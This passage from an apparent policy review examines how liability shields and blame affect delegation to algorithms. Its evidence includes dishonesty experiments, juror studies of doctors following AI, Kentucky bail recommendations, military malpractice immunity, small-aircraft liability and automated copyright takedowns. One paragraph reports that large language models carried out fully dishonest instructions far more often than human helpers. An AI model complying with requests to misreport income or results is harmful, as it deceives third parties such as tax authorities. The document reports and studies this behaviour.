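Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) recruited 597 Americans online to report ten die rolls. Participants earned 1 cent for each point reported, up to 60 cents in total. Among those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

The others had a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write down which number to report for each roll. This fell to about 50% when they picked a set of examples to train the program, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The last figure is low partly because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers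 analyzed the reported numbers instead.

Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial made lying morally easier, because people could get the program to lie without spelling out the lie. The dial can't have worked by reducing a penalty, since nobody in this experiment faced one for lying. This is a problem for shields that protect everything except willful misconduct. Turning a dial toward profit leaves much less proof of intent than writing a rule to report a six for every roll, and it was the kind of instruction that led to the most cheating.

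A second study let about 600 participants choose whether to delegate, while about 200 others had to report the rolls themselves. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vaguer, since these offered a better excuse, but about half of those with the choice delegated whichever kind of instruction they could give. As in Feier and colleagues' study, a chance to avoid blame did not lead more people to delegate to a machine.

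Human helpers were more likely than machines to refuse a dishonest request. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for reporting die rolls or taxable income. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human helpers carried out about 25% to 40% of them, even though the researchers paid them to comply. Large language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The exact rates are out of date because newer models have long since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A direct prohibition at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance the most, while general reminders about honesty did less. Software may therefore carry out harmful instructions that an operator's staff might have refused.

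### How jurors judge doctors who follow AI

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice has to guess how a court would judge the decision. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on such decisions, conducted in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and she is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, with a higher score meaning less liability. The researchers analyzed 1,356 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because participants had failed comprehension checks.

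Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated and expanded the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analyzed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table rearranges the average ratings from both papers to separate the effect of the dose from the effect of following the AI.

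| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI's advice | High dose, as AI advised | High dose, against AI's advice | Average gain from following AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.50 |

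(The later paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In a 2020 experiment, following the AI raised mock jurors' rating of a doctor by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. They therefore rated a doctor who overruled the AI to give the standard dose lower than one who followed the AI to an unusual dose. This contrasts with legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would stop doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts favor standard care. It also contrasts with the assumption in Dai and Singh's model that the standard treatment keeps a doctor safe.

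The advantage of following the AI had shrunk by about two thirds among American adults by 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, which is fair for the ranking of the four cases, but the smaller gap matters for estimating how strongly juries push doctors to follow the AI. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that this push would strengthen as medical AI became more common, since people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual, but so far it seems to have weakened. Differences between the two samples could explain some of the change.

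In the later samples, people rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally, because a doctor could not both follow the AI and give standard care. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a doctor who rejected it did neither, and all three groups rated that doctor clearly lower. A doctor who has good reason to think the standard dose is wrong for a particular patient therefore takes a legal risk by giving a different one.

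This leniency is a problem for oversight. In the two cases that the 2020 participants rated most reasonable, the doctor had followed advice that turned out to harm the patient. Such errors of commission are what checking is supposed to prevent.

### Juries as an informal shield

Jurors may also be harder on doctors who disagree with an AI and turn out to be wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Bernstein warns that radiologists could end up worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without any AI.

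Together with the chemotherapy results, this suggests that jury attitudes can informally shield doctors who follow an AI and penalize those who overrule it, even without legislation. Both effects encourage delegation. They can also make checking the AI less attractive, because a check is useful only if the doctor is willing to act on what it finds, which may mean overruling the AI.

Jurors do give some credit for checking, however. A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested this with a case in which an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist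 read it twice.

The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed either way. Negligence law is about care rather than results, so the jurors were entitled to count the second reading in the radiologist's favor. But this credit could lower a radiologist's liability without making patients safer. Suppose one in every 100 scans on which a radiologist overrules the AI contains a bleed, every such patient sues, and a finding of fault costs the radiologist $500,000. A second reading that never caught anything would still save the radiologist an average of 0.01 × 0.22 × $500,000, or $1,100 per scan. The jury would in effect be offering a safe harbor for reading the scan twice, and like any safe harbor it would be open to sham compliance. A radiologist who only glances at the scan again can claim the same protection as one who studies it, unless the other side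 can prove the difference.

The penalty for overruling an AI may come partly from mistaken beliefs about how good AI is. AJMC (2026), a medical publication, quotes a suggestion that patients could have unrealistically high expectations of AI. In an earlier experiment cited in the follow-up, telling mock jurors the AI's error rates seemed to make them less inclined to blame the radiologist, which fits this explanation. If that holds in real trials, a defendant could reduce the penalty by presenting evidence about error rates, without any change in the law.

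This complicates the case for a statutory shield. Michael Bruno, a radiologist on the follow-up team, points out in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the risk of liability could hold back investment in AI and the quality of care. But a statute that protected doctors for following AI would add to the pressure to follow it that juries may already create. If the concern is too much deference, it would make more sense to protect doctors who overrule the AI after a documented check, though that rule would face the same difficulty as the second reading.

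### Limits of the experiments

Even the recent literature appears to contain no experiments that vary legal liability itself and then measure how much people rely on an AI or check its output. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by giving participants AI recommendations that sometimes cost a stranger money, letting them pay a small fee to check the recommendations, and varying how much of the stranger's loss they have to repay. De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts that checking should stop abruptly once the repayment falls below some threshold. A gradual decline, or none, would suggest that conscience or habit accounts for some of the checking that the model attributes to money.

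The stakes in these experiments run from a few cents to about $20, and most involve blame or small payments between strangers. Someone who wouldn't bother to avoid a 44-cent loss might go to great lengths to avoid a lawsuit. The participants are students and members of online panels, whereas many operators are firms with lawyers, insurers and compliance departments. Firms probably calculate their expected liability better than students do, and may feel less guilt. If so, the Zurich results about punishment would apply to firms more readily than the results of Köbis and colleagues about moral discomfort, though neither experiment tested this.

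Participants in the jury experiments read a short account of a realistic but hypothetical case by themselves, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although what a jury would probably do affects the size of the settlement. All the cases concern doctors, so they are a poor guide to how a court would treat a landlord or a driver who trusted a machine. They also begin after a patient has been harmed, whereas a doctor deciding whether to overrule an AI has to weigh how likely that harm is, and may know more about it than any juror.

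None of these studies measured whether doctors change their behavior in response to what jurors think. To do so, doctors would first have to know what jurors think. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, the participants who could have used an algorithm to deflect blame showed no sign of having noticed this.

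## Natural experiments in which decision-makers faced less liability or blame

A judge who frees a defendant before trial risks public blame if that person commits a crime. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened when Kentucky's legislature gave judges someone else to blame. Unlike the students in laboratory studies, these judges could lose their jobs over their decisions.

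### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a Kentucky court officer phones a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether to demand money for the defendant's release. During the study period, the officer scored each defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. The total put the defendant at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. The judge could hear the risk level but not the score.

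From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail (which Albright calls "lenient bail") for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk."

The legislature wanted judges to become much more lenient. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. The scoring formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the predictions. A judge who cared only about the predictions should have ignored a recommendation that only restated them.

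After the law took effect, lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, up from 31%, but hardly changed for high-risk ones. Defendants near the cut-off provide a sharper test, because a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. Under the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Part of this gap came from the "moderate" label itself, and part came from defendants just below the cut-off having fewer felony convictions. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of nearly 40% over the 16% rate at a score of 14.

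The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points may have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the level by comparing cases on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. The gap between the two sides was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, the recommendation raised the use of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. The uncertainty is wider than this range, which ignores sampling error and relies on less than three months of data from before the law.

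### Whether fear of blame explains the change

Albright's explanation starts from the uneven way judges are blamed. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides* that people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but never learn whether a jailed one would have. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when *pB* > *J*, where *p* is the chance that the defendant misbehaves after lenient bail, *B* is the blame the judge would then face, and *J* is the expected downside to the judge of jailing someone. With invented values of *B* = 20 and *J* = 2, the judge requires money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%, and defendants with risks between 10% and 20% get lenient bail even though the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

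Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and the recommendation let them tell critics that they had followed the legislature's advice. Albright calls this a reduction in liability, using the term more loosely than the law does. The recommendation gave judges no new legal protection, because American judges are already immune from damages for nearly all their rulings. It is therefore evidence about liability shields only to the extent that people respond to blame as they do to damages.

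Albright tested some rival explanations, including that the recommendation gave judges new information about defendants. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges could already see that these defendants were low risk. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses. This could have changed which defendants came before a judge, so Albright left those offenses out of the analysis.

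Judges may also have simply done what the legislature asked, or agreed with the recommendation because disagreeing meant giving a reason. These explanations are harder to rule out, since either would increase lenient bail in exactly the cases where Albright found an increase. Judges clearly didn't feel bound by the recommendation, since they still demanded money in about half the cases it covered, but it may have persuaded some of them without offering any protection. A better test would be whether judges about to face a serious election challenger responded more than judges with safe seats.

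The evidence that judges want cover from blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large courts and found that they used risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This supports the idea that judges use algorithms as cover. However, these judges seem to have wanted cover for harsh decisions, and they could ignore scores that didn't support them.

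The effect on release was smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63% to 67%. The use of lenient bail can rise by more than the release rate because some defendants who receive it would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway. The effect may also have worn off. Esthappan cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell just as sharply as official support for them waned.

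### Unequal effects by race

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated that it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had granted lenient bail to low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races at nearly the same rate.

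Most of this gap came from differences between judges, since it shrank by 75% once Albright allowed each judge to respond differently. Judges' responses were about 4 points smaller for each additional 10 points in the Black share of their defendants. Albright suggests that judges may have expected less political cover in more racially mixed places. However, this pattern was no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county was rural, so another difference between rural and urban courts could explain it.

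Whatever the cause, the same recommendation had unequal effects because the people receiving it responded differently. A legal shield could also have unequal effects. A small landlord who could not survive a lawsuit might rely on a screening program covered by the shield much more than a large landlord would, so their tenants would be treated differently.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Albright's results show that judges followed the recommendations more, but not whether they should have. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did when they overruled a similar algorithm.

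Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the pattern across judges to estimate how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct even if that judge is no worse at telling who is risky.

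On average, overrides increased the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

For most of these judges, then, a rule that discouraged overrides would probably have reduced errors. A shield for following an algorithm can therefore be beneficial even if it weakens oversight, although it would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

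A rule that kept only the good overrides would be difficult to write. The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. But they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the less accurate judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. A safe harbor that required operators to override their system a minimum number of times would therefore not distinguish useful oversight from harmful interference.

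Fear of blame may cause some of the bad overrides. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, less accurate judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that it could also reflect closer public scrutiny of lenient decisions. If so, protecting judges who follow the algorithm might prevent some of these mistakes.

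The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crime, for example, which eases the concern that measuring judges by defendants' misconduct could be unfair to judges with other aims. An earlier draft by Angelova and colleagues (2022) also found that the less accurate judges widened the racial gap in release between equally risky defendants, so their errors did not make release decisions racially fairer. A more important limit on applying these results to AI is that this city had long used its algorithm, and used it to predict something that courts routinely record. Human overrides could be much more valuable when a system is new or its errors are hard to see.

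### Military hospitals where some patients cannot sue

The judges had political cover, but some US military doctors have had a legal shield. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied inpatient care in the Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. Active-duty patients could not sue military doctors or the government for malpractice at hospitals on base. Family members and retirees could sue over care at the same hospitals, and any patient could sue over care at a civilian hospital.

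Spending might differ between military and civilian hospitals for many reasons besides liability. Frakes and Gruber therefore measured the spending difference for active-duty patients and subtracted the difference for patients who could sue in both kinds of hospital. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the study, reports that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5% under either method. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, but Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that they died or returned to the hospital more often.

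Doctors use diagnostic tests to check their judgments, so immunity greatly reduced checking. But the skipped tests seem to have had little value for patients, which fits Shavell's argument that uncertain liability can lead to excessive care. By the same logic, a hospital that fears lawsuits over an AI system might pay for reviews that cost more than the errors they prevent.

The evidence that patients came to no harm is weaker than the evidence that doctors provided less care. Service members are healthier than most people, and a missed diagnosis might not cause a death or readmission until years later, if at all. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried, and doctors who are paid for each test might keep ordering tests even with immunity.

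A later study, *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023), found that mothers who gave birth off base received slightly more intensive care and had notably better outcomes. Liability may not be the reason, but military and civilian hospitals evidently differ in quality. Frakes and Gruber's method removes such a difference only if it is the same for active-duty patients as for everyone else. Otherwise, their comparison could understate or overstate any harm from immunity.

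They may also have underestimated how far immunity reduces testing, because the same doctors treated both patients who could sue and patients who couldn't, and may not have fully adjusted their practice for each. A doctor used to ordering a scan for retirees might order it for a young soldier as well.

### Small aircraft whose makers cannot be sued

Patients who cannot sue a military doctor can do little to prevent that doctor's mistakes, but a shield can work differently when the people who lose the right to sue can prevent accidents themselves. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. Owners and pilots then bore more of the cost of an accident. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) examined whether this made them more careful.

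A change in liability usually affects manufacturers and customers at once, so it is hard to tell whose behavior changed the accident rate. In this case, the manufacturers had built the planes at least 18 years earlier. Helland and Tabarrok compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the law, controlling for each plane's model, year of manufacture and age. Their preferred estimate is that the law reduced a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%.

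Several checks support this estimate. A separate analysis of planes that turned 18 after the law passed also found a fall of nearly 12%. When Helland and Tabarrok pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no fall. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a 15% reduction, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok puts the estimate in the published version of the study at 13.6%.

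Owners and pilots seemed to change their behavior. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds. The researchers had records of precautions only for planes that had been in accidents, so they focused on accidents that officials blamed entirely on the weather, which careful pilots should be nearly as likely to have as careless ones. In this group, pilots became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and more of the planes had been inspected within the past year.

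Some of the fall in accidents therefore came from less flying, since the estimate is per plane rather than per hour flown. That is a real safety gain, but the accident figures don't count the lost trips.

The weakest part of the study is its breakdown by type of accident. Nearly all of the reduction was in minor accidents, which made up only 12% of the total. The estimates imply that these accidents almost disappeared, an effect Helland and Tabarrok themselves consider too large to be believable. They found no reduction in accidents that badly damaged or destroyed a plane. This makes sense if pilots were already doing what they could to avoid being killed. But the finding undermines their estimate that the law would have prevented about 58 deaths at 1993 accident levels, because that estimate assumes that deadly accidents fell as much as minor ones.

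Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90% between 1976 and 1986, and that the resulting older fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. A shield could therefore save lives by making newer planes affordable, even if it didn't make any pilot more careful. Helland and Tabarrok control for a plane's age, so their estimate should mostly exclude this benefit. It also excludes a possible harm, which is that manufacturers have less reason to design new planes to stay safe past 18 years if they expect their liability to end then.

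### When care shifts to someone else

Helland and Tabarrok use a simple model to explain why shielding one party can make another more careful. Suppose an accident causes a loss *L*, the manufacturer pays a share *s* of it, and the owner bears the rest. A manufacturer who takes a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by *x* saves *xsL* on average, while an owner who does so saves *x*(1 − *s*)*L*. A shield for the manufacturer reduces *s*, so the owner gains more from being careful and the manufacturer gains less. Because the shares add up to one, no division of the loss gives both parties the full incentive of *xL*.

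In the earlier example of an operator choosing between an unchecked and a checked machine, the check costs $5 a decision and reduces expected harm from $40 to $10. An operator who bears a fraction *b* of the harm saves $30*b* by checking, and so checks only if *b* is more than one sixth. If the developer pays for all the harm, the operator doesn't check. Shielding the developer and making the operator liable instead would lead the operator to check, just as the 1994 law gave owners more reason to inspect their planes.

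Aircraft owners became more careful because they bore the loss themselves, but the harm from automated decisions often falls on someone else, such as a tenant whom a screening program wrongly rejects. If the law shields both the developer and the landlord, the tenant bears the loss and can do almost nothing to prevent it. Shielding the developer makes the operator more careful only if the operator remains liable or bears the loss itself, as when a firm uses an AI agent to manage its own accounts.

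The party left with the loss also has to know about the risk and be able to reduce it. Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not apply elsewhere, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots get a great deal of safety information. A pilot can have the engine inspected or avoid flying at night. A hospital can likewise test an AI system on its own past scans, restrict it to easy cases, or have a doctor read the scans first. A small clinic may have neither the data nor the staff to do this. If the developer is shielded, such a clinic could avoid the risk only by not using the system, and that might be worse for patients if the system makes fewer errors than the clinic's doctors.

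The 1994 law couldn't make manufacturers less careful about planes they had already built, but a shield for AI developers would weaken their incentive to keep correcting systems they had already sold. The closest equivalent to an old plane is an AI model released for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Ending liability for such a model after some number of years would mainly affect the people still using it. However, an aircraft designer might give little thought to what happens after the law's 18-year limit. AI models become outdated much faster, so a time limit short enough to matter would also be short enough for developers to plan around.

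## Online platforms: immunity and automated moderation

Any site that lets the public post has to decide what to take down, and the largest sites leave most of those decisions to software. US law gives platforms two different shields. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from most liability for what their users post, whether or not they moderate. Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects them from liability for users' copyright infringement, but to keep that protection, a site that hosts material must remove it when a copyright owner complains and must cut off repeat infringers. Many firms operate under both laws, so comparing their conduct under each gives some idea of how conditions on a shield change what platforms do. The comparison is rough, since software can recognize a copied song much more easily than a libel.

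### From Prodigy to Section 230

In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, posted messages accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, whereas a bookshop is usually liable only if it had reason to know what was in the book. In 1991 a federal court had treated a rival service, CompuServe, like a bookshop because it had little control over what it carried. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it controlled content through guidelines, people who could delete posts, and software that screened for offensive words. A service that checked its users' posts therefore faced more liability than one that didn't.

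Congress passed Section 230 the next year, largely to remove this penalty. One provision bars treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. Another protects a platform that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Neither distinguishes human from automated moderation, so Section 230 doesn't encourage automation the way a shield for machine decisions alone would. It doesn't cover federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, but defendants have invoked it against many other kinds of claim, including credit reporting claims.

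Section 230 did not specify whether a platform is liable for a harmful post that it knows about and leaves up. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled the point for most courts. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received abusive calls as often as every two minutes. He complained to the company and later sued it for removing the posts too slowly and failing to screen out new ones. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even though Zeran had told it about the posts.

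The court worried that making platforms liable on notice would give them an incentive to remove whatever anyone complained about. A platform would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and it would risk liability only if it left the post up. A year later Congress adopted much the same notice rule for copyright, so the court's prediction can be checked.

### What the copyright safe harbor requires

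Under Section 512, a copyright owner sends a host a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy. The host removes the copy and tells the user, who can object by sending a counter notice. If the owner doesn't then sue, the host restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days.

| | Section 230 | Section 512 (hosts) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | None for most claims | Removal on notice, and a policy of cutting off repeat infringers |
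| Platform ignores a valid complaint | Still protected | Can lose its protection |
| Platform removes lawful material by mistake | Protected if it acted in good faith | Protected if it acted in good faith and honors counter notices |

A host that loses the safe harbor is not automatically liable, since the copyright owner must still prove that the host is legally responsible for its users' infringement. If the owner succeeds, courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

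### Automated notices

Copyright owners now delegate much of their search for infringement to software. Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to the Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that the service processed more than 5 billion in 2025. Many of the reported links were not in Google's index.

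*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most detailed study of these requests. It uses a random sample of roughly 1,800 from 108 million requests submitted over six months in 2013, almost all to Google's search service. Every request in the sample appeared to be automated. Law graduates compared the work named in each request with the material it targeted.

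In 4.2% of requests, the work named clearly didn't match the material targeted. One request on behalf of Paramount named the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but targeted a copy of *Anchorman*. The reviewers also found that 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity. The most common problem, in 15.4% of requests, was failing to meet the law's requirements for a notice, such as identifying the work clearly. The next most common was a possible fair use defense, in 7.3%. Some senders were still reporting links to file-sharing sites that had closed the year before.

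A questionable request can still be justified. More than two thirds of the requests targeted torrent and file-search sites, where even a badly written notice may point to a pirated film. On the other hand, the reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when they could no longer find the material.

Google seems to have rejected few of the questionable requests. Urban and colleagues cite Google's reported overall removal rate of 97.5%. If that rate held for their sample, Google refused at most 2.5% of requests, so it must have granted more than 90% of the questionable ones.

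People also sent many questionable notices. In a second sample, of requests about Google's image search, individuals and small businesses had written most of the notices themselves, and there were serious questions about 70% of the sample. One person had sent 53% of the requests, all probably invalid. About 37% of the rest were questionable, still a higher share than among the automated requests. The comparison is between amateurs and professionals as well as between people and software, so it doesn't show that automating a given sender's notices would improve them. But it suggests that replacing software with people would not fix the system.

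Both groups lose little when they make mistakes. A sender is liable only for knowingly misrepresenting a claim, and then only for damages the victim can prove. The online services interviewed for the study considered suing for these damages too slow and expensive to be worthwhile.

### Why the safe harbor rewards over-removal

The safe harbor requires a host to remove material after a complaint, but not to check whether the complaint is valid. Suppose a host receives 1,000 notices, 280 of them invalid, and each lawful item is worth $50 to the user who posted it. Reviewing the notices costs $5 each, or $5,000 in total. The reviewers save all 280 lawful items but mistakenly leave up three infringing ones, which cost the host the minimum statutory damages of $750 each. Review therefore costs the host $7,250 and preserves $14,000 of value, nearly all of it for users, while removing everything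 automatically would cost the host almost nothing.

The services in the study described similar reasoning. Most said they took material down even when they were unsure the claim was valid, and four reported removing everything they received notices about. One service with a rigorous process for reviewing borderline cases described rejecting a notice as "betting the company."

Counter notices are supposed to correct mistaken removals, but only one of the services and copyright owners interviewed reported more than a handful a year. Users may not know copyright law, and they may fear a large company's lawyers. Search engines don't have to tell a page's owner that they have removed a link to it. A two-week wait can also make restoration pointless for a user commenting on a current event.

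These results largely support the prediction in *Zeran*, but not every service over-removed. Most of the services in the study received few enough notices for people to review them, and some such services have reported rejecting more than half of the notices they receive. Services with loyal users were more willing to contest notices, partly because they feared losing those users. The safe harbor's incentive to over-remove is therefore strongest when a platform receives too many notices for people to review and loses little by wrongly removing users' material.

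Urban and colleagues recommend changing the legal risks for hosts and for those who send them takedown notices. Senders would have to swear that their claims of infringement are accurate, and victims of bogus notices could recover damages more easily. Lower statutory damages would make it less risky for a host to reject a doubtful notice. Urban and colleagues also want services that process notices automatically to flag questionable ones for human review and make routine spot checks. These changes would make the safe harbor depend more on correct decisions and less on removal.

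### YouTube's Content ID

Some platforms have gone beyond what the safe harbor requires. YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007, the year Viacom sued it for $1 billion. The system compares every upload with reference files from copyright owners. When it finds a match, it follows the owner's standing instructions to block the video, track it, or pay the owner the advertising revenue.

In 2025 Content ID generated 2.5 billion claims, more than 99% of copyright actions on YouTube, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the claims and won 67% of those disputes.

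Both figures are poor measures of accuracy. Uploaders might leave a claim undisputed because it is correct, because they don't understand it, or because the video earns too little to make a dispute worthwhile. An uploader's win doesn't prove that the claim was wrong either. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the site counts a dispute as won if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond within 30 days. Successful disputes amount to about 0.35% of all claims. If all of them involved real errors, that would be the minimum error rate, but the true rate could be many times higher.

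A better test is to upload videos whose copyright status is already known. *Out of Tune*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, did this with several thousand private videos. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. Because the researchers chose what to upload, the first figure is not the share of real claims that are wrong. They found the matching technology advanced and attributed the errors mainly to YouTube's rules about who can use the system. Major labels used it more effectively than independent ones, and "copyright trolls" were responsible for many of the false claims. Better software would not solve that problem, because it would still match uploads against claims that nobody has properly checked.

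Liability cannot fully explain Content ID either. Copyright owners choose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of claims, and by the end of 2024 the system had paid them over $12 billion. This revenue gives them a reason to want the system whatever the law requires. It also means that someone can make money from a false claim unless the uploader objects.

Automated enforcement may also benefit users. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) argues that it may let platforms be more hospitable to some kinds of user content, though it may also burden fair use. A fan video that would have been removed after a notice can stay online if the copyright owner takes the revenue instead.

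### *Cox v. Sony* and the liability behind a safe harbor

A safe harbor gives a firm a reason to meet its conditions only if the firm would otherwise expect to pay damages. In March 2026 the Supreme Court removed much of the liability that firms could expect under copyright law. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who repeatedly downloaded pirated music. Over two years Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices and terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, courts had ruled that Cox's policy on repeat infringers was too weak to qualify for the safe harbor, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

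All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven held that a provider contributes to infringement only if it induces users to infringe or offers a service tailored to infringement. Knowing that particular customers will infringe is not enough. Sony objected that this would leave the safe harbor with no effect. The majority answered that the safe harbor is only a defense and creates no liability.

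Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but warned that internet providers now have little reason to keep complying with Section 512. The earlier example of the checked and unchecked machine shows why. If an operator without protection pays a fraction *b* of the harm it causes, the unchecked machine costs it $1 + $40*b* per decision. The checked machine, which qualifies for the safe harbor, costs $6. The operator checks only if *b* is above one eighth, because below that the check costs more than the liability it avoids.

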